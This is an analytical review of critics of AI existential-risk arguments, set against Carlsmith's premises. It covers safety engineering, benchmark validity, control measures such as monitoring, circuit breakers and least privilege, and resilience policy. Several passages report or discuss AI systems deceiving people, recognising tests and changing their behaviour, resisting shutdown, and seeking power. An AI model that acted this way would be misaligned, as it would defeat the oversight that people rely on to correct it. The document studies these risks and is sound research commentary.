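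The mechanism is plausible, because an investor who hears that a product might take over the world learns that somebody thinks it is very powerful. But the chapter offers almost no evidence that this happens. It gives no source for its sentence about the Streisand effect. To support its claim that people who warn about AI have sped up the industry, it cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained why the technology now scared him. The interview is evidence that one of AI's builders is afraid of it, but not that his fear attracted customers. The chapter also quotes OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement, which described both the enormous benefits human-level AI could bring and the enormous damage it could do. That is a better example, because OpenAI was looking for staff and donors, though it had no product to sell.

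Researchers could test this by showing one random group of investors a warning about extinction and another a neutral description of AI, then comparing how much money each group put into AI companies. They could do the same with potential users. AI Now cites no such study.

The AAAI report on which the chapter relies is skeptical of the idea. The report's own chapter on ethics and safety mentions the suspicion that companies stress extreme outcomes to make their work seem important and to divert attention from harms they already cause. But it says it is reasonable to wonder "whether companies really benefit from a narrative that their technology will end humanity". It does agree with AI Now that a sense of inevitability could prevent any effective response.

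Some warnings have clearly led people to oppose the industry. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. The signatories included Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, added that, according to a poll, Americans did not want superintelligence. The poll was apparently Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 adults. Its result deserves some caution because the institute that publicized it was campaigning for the ban.

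A year later, the head of Meta announced that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported that calls to halt the race grew in response, and that one member of Congress asked how many more AI engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before lawmakers regulated the industry. The arms race argument also has mixed effects on companies. Export controls may protect American AI developers from Chinese competition, but they stop American chip makers from selling to a very large market.

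This counter-evidence is incomplete too. Somebody can support a ban on superintelligence and still use a chatbot every day, and a warning could raise both investment and demands for regulation. A company could also ask for restraint out of self-interest. Although Samrat X and Manoj Sharma (2026) noted in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the heads of leading AI companies had come to back calls for slowing AI down, perhaps for self-serving reasons, they still thought that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

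AI Now's argument would be stronger if it separated two claims. The first, that company leaders attract investment by promising AGI, is probably true, and some of those leaders also mention its dangers. The second, that independent scientists help the industry by warning people about AGI, is so far only an assertion.

### Khlaaf and safety engineering

AI Now's more technical work comes from its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whose earlier work included nuclear plants and autonomous vehicles. In those fields, developers have to show that a system is safe enough before anyone uses it. They list the hazards, work out which combinations of failures could lead to each one, and estimate how likely those combinations are. If the risk is above the highest level that society will accept, known as the risk threshold, they redesign the system or add safeguards.

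Suppose a reactor overheats only if its main cooling pump and its backup both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But if both pumps depend on one power supply that fails once in 500 years, the chance of overheating is at least 1 in 500. Much of the engineer's job is finding shared dependencies like this. An army that uses one general AI model in several systems creates the same kind of dependency, because one flaw in the model could affect them all.

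Thresholds can be extremely strict. In civil aviation, a failure that would destroy an aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the statistical rule used for the hospital's chest scans, showing this through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers therefore rely heavily on analyzing the design part by part, which is very hard to do with a language model because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

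In 2024, Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker applied this reasoning to military uses of foundation models, which are large general models that others adapt for their own purposes. They criticized policymakers for concentrating on whether AI might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons while armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and to choose targets. Commercial models are trained on personal data that an adversary could use to find and target people, and connecting these models to military systems gives attackers new ways to compromise those systems. They concluded that it may be necessary to keep military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

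Their complaint about weapons of mass destruction is partly technical, because they treat that danger as hypothetical. METR reports a test by OpenAI in which an AI model's plans for such weapons beat experts' plans 72% of the time. Planning a weapon isn't the same as building one, but the result makes it harder to treat the danger as speculation.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Myers West, is about society's risk thresholds for dangerous technology. These grew out of Cold War nuclear risk analyses, and governments have not agreed on any for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have meanwhile promoted their own looser standards, justifying them by an arms race and speculative existential risks. The paper calls this "safety revisionism" because the new standards use the word "safety" without the methods that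 gave it a definite meaning.

Fear of catastrophe could loosen a standard. Someone who thinks that losing the AI race carries a 1% chance of killing a billion people will count that as an expected loss of ten million lives. Compared with that, a targeting system that makes a few hundred fatal mistakes a year can look acceptable, even though those deaths are real and the ten million figure is only as reliable as the guess behind it.

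This is a fair criticism of people who use existential risk to justify a race, but it is less fair to AI safety as a whole, since many in the field want to stop the race. According to AAAI's report, researchers worried about immediate harms and those worried about the future have long worked together against lethal autonomous weapons.

Khlaaf's work mainly bears on Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. If armies are deploying models that don't meet the standards they apply to other equipment, there is less reason to hope that testing and regulation will catch dangerous systems. METR makes a related point that an AI running major military functions would have power and resources it could use for sabotage if its goals differed from people's. An AI that sought power would also have less need to seize it if an army had already given it some.

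Her remedy of keeping general models out of targeting and command systems would protect civilians from a model's errors and also deny a power-seeking system some of its most useful tools. Someone who worries about extinction could support it without accepting anything else AI Now says.

### AI Now on superintelligence in 2026

By late 2026, superintelligence was a major political subject, but AI Now's staff were mostly talking about other things. The institute's list of *Press* appearances for October and November includes comments on data centers, on a climate pledge for AI with no concrete targets, and on an essay by an OpenAI executive, which Kate Brennan of AI Now dismissed as a private company's advocacy "for its own benefit".

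Khlaaf came closest to addressing existential risk directly, in a November 10 article for which WIRED asked ten experts about the real dangers of AI. According to the institute's summary, she separated real concerns about AI safety from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to the established field of risk assessment and its rigorous standards and methods.

"Unsubstantiated" is a criticism of the evidence, and by itself it gives no reason to think any particular premise is false. The criticism does apply to Carlsmith's probabilities. Like a nuclear risk analysis, his argument assigns a probability to each step in a chain of events, but an engineer can look up how often pumps fail, while Carlsmith had to rely on judgment. A safety engineer therefore has good reason to distrust his 5% estimate, though the true figure could be higher or lower.

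Khlaaf's own field also puts the burden of proof on the developer. To get a license, the operator of a nuclear plant has to explain how a meltdown could happen and show that its safeguards would prevent one. It can't just point out that nobody has substantiated the risk. An engineer would leave out a hazard if nobody could describe how it might occur, and many stories about extinction are too vague to pass that test. But a system that resists correction because being switched off would stop it from finishing its task is a specific hazard that engineers can look for. Under the standards Khlaaf defends, a company would have to show that it had dealt with that hazard before it deployed the system.

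## Papers on measuring general intelligence and on whether AI works as claimed

The AI Now Institute's chapter on AGI cites three academic papers on how people define and test machine intelligence. These papers, and three earlier ones by the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and her co-authors, come closer than the political essays to addressing the technical premises of the AI risk argument.

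None of the six papers discloses money from the Ford, MacArthur or Omidyar foundations, but four have indirect links to them. Raji and a co-author wrote one at AI Now, and a co-author of another works at Data & Society. The Mozilla Foundation, a partner in the 2023 pledge and in Humanity AI, helped pay for a third and was one of Raji's employers when she wrote a fourth.

### Why no benchmark measures general ability

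A benchmark is a shared set of test data and a scoring method that researchers use to compare their systems. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that no such test can measure general ability. Raji was then at Mozilla and the University of California, Berkeley. Emily Bender and one other author were at the University of Washington, and the remaining two, including Alex Hanna, at Google Research. The paper lists no funder.

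"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper argues that adding more questions to a benchmark wouldn't make it general, just as adding more rooms wouldn't make the museum complete.

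Their objection is about construct validity, or whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Shared tests became popular in the 1980s for narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, where researchers could ask whether the test resembled the job. Researchers later used the same format for "visual understanding" or "language understanding", which have no clear boundaries.

ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, took its categories from 12 branches of an English word database that other people had built for another purpose. About 45% of the photographs came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. The creators of GLUE, a set of language tests, informally asked colleagues for ideas for tasks, received 30, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing. Doing well on GLUE shows only that a system can do the remaining tasks in English.

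Average scores hide further problems. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but someone checking whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat wants at least 99%. Companies still advertise such averages. In January 2021, Microsoft called beating the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues explicitly set AGI aside and discuss only claims about general ability within a field such as vision or language. Their argument therefore weakens one kind of evidence for Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build very capable planning systems, but it gives no reason to think the premise is false.

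### What a high score is evidence of

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that dangerously capable AI is less than ten years away, and then a model scores high on a famous benchmark. If the benchmark measures the abilities that matter, a high score might be 80% likely when such AI is near and 20% likely when it is far off. The reader's estimate should then rise to about 63%, whereas a low score should have lowered it to about 10%.

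If models can do well by learning the quirks of the test, a high score might be 60% likely whether or not dangerous AI is near. In that case, the score shouldn't change the 30% estimate. A reader who had raised it to 63% should return to 30% but go no lower, because a high score on a bad test isn't evidence that dangerous AI is far off either.

The same criticism applies to skeptics who rely on low scores. Anyone who concluded from the first ARC-AGI-3 results in March 2026 that AI had a long way to go was trusting a benchmark as much as Microsoft had. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) gives reasons to be cautious when reporting how language systems fail. Its acknowledgments list both Raji and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher.

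Most real benchmarks fall between the two cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that validity isn't a single yes-or-no property, and that a test can detect a meaningful change in a model even if it measures broad ability poorly. So a high score should usually slightly raise a reader's estimate of the model's broad ability.

### Danger without generality

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) examines what people mean by AGI. Its authors worked at the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, the company Vijil and Google Research, and they name no funder.

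They argue that calling something "intelligent", like calling it "healthy", both describes and praises it, so defining intelligence means deciding which abilities are worth having. OpenAI chose the ability to do economically valuable work. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a machine that could walk into an average American home and make coffee, while a well-known framework from 2023 leaves out physical tasks without saying why. The authors object when technical experts make such choices on everyone's behalf and present them as neutral, though they don't think the choices themselves are mistakes.

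This objection is mainly political and hardly affects the first premise. The authors themselves point out that Nick Bostrom denied that superintelligence has to be "general", and Carlsmith's argument doesn't need generality either. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he explains strategic awareness as roughly the ability to answer certain questions as well as people can, and to use the answers in making plans. The questions include what would happen if the system had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Researchers can test for this without agreeing on what general intelligence is, and Raji and her co-authors recommend tests of specific abilities.

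One of the choices that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss bears on the third premise, about the difficulty of building systems that don't seek power. Bostrom and many AI researchers treat intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. On this view, a brilliant machine could devote itself to making paperclips. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that people could instead count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence, and try to build machines that have it.

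Carlsmith's third premise would be much less likely if very capable systems automatically had good judgment about goals, but changing the definition of intelligence can't make that true. A paperclip machine that didn't count as intelligent under the new definition would be just as good at acquiring steel. The authors don't claim otherwise, since they are asking which machines people should want. The machine they imagine could also decide "how or whether to resist" its assignments, which is close to what many AI safety researchers fear. Its safety would depend on whether its judgment was good and whether it objected openly or worked against its owners in secret.

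Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors went further a year later in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). The co-authors include Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, and Margaret Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had both criticized the 2023 pause letter. Others worked at Google and at universities in several countries. They disclosed funding from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, the US National Institutes of Health, and a National Science Foundation program run with Amazon.

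They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and assume they share a goal.
- **Supercharging bad science.** Vague goals make for claims that nobody can refute. One team described a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers present political and ethical choices as technical ones.
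- **Goal lottery.** Luck or money decides what the field pursues. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be misguided.
- **Generality debt.** Researchers put off deciding what a system is for by calling it general. The authors list eight things that "general" can mean.
- **Normalized exclusion.** The people whom AI will affect, and experts in other fields, have little say in its goals.

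They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead. They admit they can't rule out that the field only needs a better definition of AGI. But they expect the word to feed hype however carefully anyone defines it, and to help people who promise utopia or predict disaster ask for more power and money.

The trap about bad science is a good reason to distrust announcements that AGI is near. Confident predictions that today's methods will fail also deserve distrust, because experts once wrongly dismissed the neural networks that now dominate. The recommendation could lower the probability of Carlsmith's second premise, about the incentives to build capable planning systems, but probably not by much. Those incentives come from the jobs such systems could do, and a company can build systems for those jobs without mentioning AGI.

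### Systems that don't work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct technical objection of the six papers. Its four authors were at Berkeley, Brown University, the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of California, Los Angeles. They thank the Mozilla Foundation and the Algorithmic Justice League for financial support but do not say who funds the League.

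Their main claim is that many AI products on the market fail. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people it accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to take their English exam. The company labeled 97% of the UK tests suspicious. The government lacked the expertise to check the results and started canceling visas anyway.

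"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines 283 cases, from a public database of over 800 AI incidents and controversies, in which the technology itself failed. It sorts the failures into four groups: systems that attempt the impossible, such as predicting criminality from a face; systems with engineering faults; systems that break down in real conditions; and systems that never had the abilities the seller advertised.

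They complain that critics of AI also assume that it works. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. For example, many people feared that Cambridge Analytica could manipulate voters by reading their personalities, but its product was barely better than chance at assigning personality scores.

The authors then apply this to existential risk, calling the fear of losing control of a very intelligent machine "extremely premature". They argue that people who worry about AI working too well are assuming that it works in the first place, and that those who worry about alignment are assuming that the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated objective.

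The claim that AI doesn't work is a technical objection because it gives a reason to doubt the first premise. In 2022, it was a fair reply to anyone who expected dangerous AI within a few years. It is a much weaker reply about 2070, the date in Carlsmith's premises, and the database can't show how often AI fails because its authors deliberately selected failures. Many government systems described as AI are also simple models built on rules of thumb that people wrote by hand. Idaho's formula for setting disability benefits came from data, but its makers had to throw out two-thirds of the records because of errors and nonsensical entries. Failures like these can be scandals, but they are almost no evidence of what a large language model can do. By late 2026, language models had proved famous conjectures and rewritten large programs, so the claim that AI doesn't work is no longer a general reason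 to doubt the first premise, though it is still a good reason to check any particular product.

The point about alignment has a different problem, because Carlsmith's third premise rests largely on the idea that developers don't directly choose a system's goals. He doesn't assume that companies can make AI pursue any goal they state. Evidence that companies struggle to make AI do what they want therefore gives his premise some support. The support isn't strong, because most of the 2022 cases involve systems too weak to achieve much, while Carlsmith worries about systems that are very good at achieving the wrong thing.

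Raji and colleagues also point out that broken products are easier to regulate. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Such laws could help people like Russell now, but they would be less useful against a system that did everything its seller promised while also pursuing its own goals.

### Safety features that people ignored

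Raji wrote an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), with Roel Dobbe at the AI Now Institute, then part of New York University. They posted it online in 2024, but the newest works they cite date from 2020. They reread a standard research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. They name no funder.

The agenda sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong. Raji and Dobbe took three of its problems and looked for real cases.

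The first problem is safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without hurting anyone. An Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 after failing to identify her as a pedestrian. Everyone expected a test car to make mistakes, and federal investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture at Uber. Managers could review recordings of how their safety drivers behaved but "rarely did so". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the autopilot at any time, but he relied on it too much and didn't react.

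Another problem is avoiding harmful side effects. Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe argue that such harms aren't always unexpected, because a company may knowingly accept harm to others when it stands to benefit.

The last problem is scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when its work takes a lot of resources to check. A Texas cancer center spent $62 million on an IBM Watson tool that learned from guidelines and journals because privacy laws kept it from patients' records. Regulators approved a new cancer drug based on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but Watson would not have changed its advice based on four cases.

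Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers focus too much on what the developer can control and too little on managers, users and the people at risk. Dobbe, now at Delft University of Technology, repeated the complaint in the title of *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), his response to the International AI Safety Report.

This work mostly bears on the fourth premise, that some systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage. The Uber and Tesla crashes make that premise somewhat more likely, because an off switch is little use if the person beside it isn't paying attention. Other details support Carlsmith's hope that small accidents will serve as warnings. Investigators found the causes of both crashes, and the cancer center dropped Watson before any doctor used it to treat a real patient. The authors chose these four cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show which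 outcome is more common.

The authors also want researchers to base safety work on real cases, not only on theory. This is sensible for cars, which crash often enough to study, but it can't be the only method for a disaster that nobody could study afterward.

### Better tests

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) offer an answer to that difficulty in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*. Half of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic or Hugging Face, and the rest at Berkeley, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper names no funder. They write that testing for real-world risks can begin before harm happens. Aircraft makers simulate a new design before anyone flies in it, and drug companies test in stages. Monitoring after release then catches what the early tests missed, as when reports to a US database revealed a rare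 heart problem in some young men after COVID-19 vaccination.

AI testing is far from this standard. By the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it. Good testing is also expensive. In 2022, running one large set of benchmarks on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialized chips for the open ones. Older tests such as GLUE ran on a laptop in a few hours.

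The authors suggest starting with high-risk uses such as medicine, law, education and finance, and they don't discuss loss of control. But they say that many safety questions have no valid, reliable test yet. This weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism about his third premise, which is that testing would catch many failures. If governments and companies built the testing system the authors describe, the premise would be less likely to be true.

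Many AI safety researchers agree that current tests are poor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that some evaluations have lost validity because models can recognize a test and change their behavior. The evaluation group Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6 and decided that the results weren't reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Weidinger and colleagues don't discuss this problem, which can make even a test that closely resembles real use unreliable.

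AI safety researchers also study ordinary malfunctions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an early version of the International AI Safety Report, has a section on products that don't do what people expect. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a common reason that deployed systems fail. But they searched mainly for peer-reviewed work and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place.

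At least one benchmark study has had support from both sides of the funding divide. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks, and one of its authors acknowledges support from the MacArthur Foundation and another from Coefficient Giving, the large AI safety funder. The authors want to improve safety testing, and they worry that people will use the weaknesses they found in safety benchmarks to argue against it.

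## "AI as Normal Technology" and the case against loss of control

Raji and her co-authors doubted that AI worked well enough to be dangerous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, share some of those doubts about present systems. But in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and argue that people can stay in control anyway. They therefore address the later steps of the AI risk argument, about what happens once somebody has built very capable AI.

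"AI as Normal Technology" counts even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, because they changed society over decades and people and institutions shaped the result. The paper contrasts this with a picture of AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent and act for itself.

### Who paid

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, published the essay in April 2025. The institute's *Major Supporters* lists Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Group among about twenty donors that have each given it more than $10,000 since 2016. The Ford Foundation's *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University Inc* records a $450,000 grant for general support that ended in September 2024. Two organizations associated with the Omidyar Group pledged $3.25 million over five years for general operations, and the Charles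 Koch Foundation, better known for supporting libertarian causes, pledged the same amount to the institute's endowment, according to the Knight Institute.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where the authors work, also has varied donors. In 2024 the MacArthur Foundation awarded it $750,000 over three years, and the center reports a $600,000 gift from the search company DuckDuckGo.

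The essay's acknowledgments name no funder. The grant that most closely matches the authors' own research came from Open Philanthropy, which is on the other side of the debate. Its *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark* records $863,143 for a project that Narayanan leads, under its program on risks from advanced AI. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the authors' paper with colleagues on testing AI agents, also acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy. Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar are only indirectly linked to the essay, so the essay is mainly useful as a comparison with work they supported more directly.

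### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Diffusion spreads the products through workplaces and institutions, which may have to reorganize before they benefit much. A laboratory can invent something in months, but most of the benefits and harms come with diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

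"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. The gains came when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

Diffusion is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The authors and their colleagues had compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as who will commit another crime. Most of these systems used statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. A tool for predicting sepsis, from the medical software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for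 sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already recognized.

AI also learns more slowly when a task is dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took over two decades because an error on the road can kill someone.

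This argument mainly concerns Carlsmith's fourth premise, that some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. If hospitals, banks and power companies adopt AI slowly, fewer systems will be in a position to do that much harm, and people will see smaller failures first. The argument also slightly weakens his second premise, about incentives, since an unreliable agent is worth less to buyers.

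But AI could spread slowly and still do so before Carlsmith's deadline. His premises run to 2070, and if AI takes 40 years to spread, as electricity did, counting from 2025, it will have spread by 2065. Slow adoption also doesn't protect an organization from AI that others run. A bank can take ten years to install its own system and still lose its money in an afternoon to someone else's. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point about human criminals a year later in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they wrote that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". An AI system acting against its owner's wishes doesn't need to go through that process either.

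### Intelligence and power

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the word "intelligence" has confused the debate and that what matters for safety is power, defined as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

On this view, disaster would come in two steps. AI systems become more capable and so gain more power, and then people lose control of them. Many AI safety researchers are pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they try to make sure that powerful systems will have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining that power.

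They are optimistic about this because they expect people who use AI to be about as capable as AI alone. Chess is an exception, since a human partner adds almost nothing to a chess program, but they think few real tasks depend so heavily on rapid calculation. In many others, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already close to that limit. They make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't count most existing persuasion tests as evidence against the second prediction, because the stakes were too low. In one, the AI had to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do unprompted.

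If they are right, Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered, becomes less likely, because people with good tools could fight back. Their prediction about persuasion, if correct, would also rule out one of the abilities that could make a system dangerous under his first premise, but not others such as hacking and scientific research. The idea that humans are already near the limit has not held up in research. Chance does not limit how well a system can prove theorems, and by late 2026 AI had proved famous conjectures that people had failed to prove.

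Comparing AI with people who use AI also assumes that those people can rely on their AI tools. That is reasonable if a single system goes wrong and thousands of others can help contain it, but much less so if most of those others are copies of the same model.

### Control without alignment

Discussions of how to control AI tend, in the authors' view, to concentrate on two extremes. Alignment leaves safety decisions to the AI itself. Requiring a person to approve every action is so slow that the person starts approving everything, or the company loses business to a less careful rival. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a range of methods in between:

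- auditing a system before and during use, and monitoring it so that people can step in when its behavior changes
- circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold
- "least privilege", a rule from computer security under which each program gets only the access it needs for its task
- making actions reversible
- using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones

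They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of this kind of supervision, much as factory work shifted from making things by hand to running machines.

These are substantial reasons to doubt the fourth premise. They also make the third, about the difficulty of building systems that don't seek power, matter less, because a company that can't tell what its model's goals are can still deny it access to the payroll system.

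This is reassuring to the extent that the controls work against a system trying to get around them. A pump's fail-safe doesn't have to withstand attempts by the pump to disable it. Computer security is a better guide because it has to work against intelligent opponents, but intruders regularly get into networks whose owners took security seriously.

The case against loss of control also depends on whether companies will use the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor think they mostly will, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and regulators can deal with the rest. Their evidence is the self-driving car industry. Waymo had the strongest safety culture and is ahead, while Uber had a lax one and had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise, which was more aggressive than Waymo, lost its license and was due to close in 2025. They admit that social media companies neglected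 safety for years without commercial consequences, partly because it was hard to trace a particular harm to a particular product. Harm from an AI system that gathered power discreetly would also be harder to trace than a car crash.

"AI as Normal Technology" explicitly leaves out military AI, which it treats as needing a separate analysis because it involves classified capabilities. This is a large omission, because armies are already deploying general AI models, as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has complained, and a weapons system starts out with power that other systems would have to acquire.

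### Catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether its true value is zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already set, and more measurements settled whether it would hit. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening within a decade mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so more measurements can't settle it.

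The distinction is useful, but it doesn't make a risk small. Suppose there is an 80% chance that advanced AI will never seek power in harmful ways, and a 20% chance that it will, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 25%. The overall risk is then a fifth of 25%, or 5%, the same figure Carlsmith estimated in 2021. Research might later move it to zero or to 25%. Until then, 5% is the number to plan with, just as astronomers took the 2% seriously enough to keep measuring.

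Narayanan and Kapoor expect the answer to be close to zero because organizations trust a system with an important job only after it has behaved well in many minor ones. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system the chance. If a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it.

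This is a good answer to the paperclip story, and it counts against Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. It works less well against a system that behaves well because it knows it is being tested, a possibility researchers call deceptive alignment. "AI as Normal Technology" describes this as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. The paper points out that developers can examine a model's internals, which a fraud investigator can't do with a suspect, and that better AI will also be better at detecting deception.

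Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns that people could soon lose control of AI, finds the same evidence more worrying. According to Prospect, he told the New York Times that researchers were catching AIs in what looked like blatant lies that no one had instructed or trained them to tell. Both sides agree that models deceive people, but they disagree about whether the people checking the models will keep up. Calling deception an engineering problem doesn't settle that disagreement, because engineers don't solve every problem in time.

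### Resilience and nonproliferation

The policy part of the essay opposes nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people or countries can get powerful AI. Governments can try this by restricting chip exports, requiring licenses to build models, or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that such limits won't hold, because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. The limits would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect everything built on it. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

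Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Many of their proposals would help however AI turns out. These include early warning systems, whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reporting and better defenses for critical infrastructure. Other proposals, such as encouraging competition and open models, are a gamble. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and say that policymakers should be ready to change course.

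Resilience would lower the probability of the fourth and fifth premises, but only if governments pay for it. In their 2026 article, the authors complained that governments had been reluctant to invest in it, which meant that much of the protection they were counting on was still missing. They blamed sclerosis in the federal government and the fact that regulating AI companies is politically easier than regulating society at large.

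In that article, Kapoor and Narayanan answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labor market but thought that AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action. They argued that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They did not reject every precaution. They thought that voluntary tests before a model's release were fairly mild and could give defenders time to prepare, and that export controls on chips were also modest. They warned that policymakers who didn't invest in resilience might be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

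### Why they distrust the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued against assigning probabilities to existential risk from AI. They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic, and that all three fail for this risk.

Inductive estimates of risk rely on similar past cases, as when an insurer uses the records of similar drivers to estimate how likely a driver is to crash. There are no such cases for human extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

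Estimating a risk by deduction requires a reliable model of how the event happens. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit Earth, but scientists can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to rare large ones. They can use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate roughly how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, some people have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but even a correct estimate would have no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

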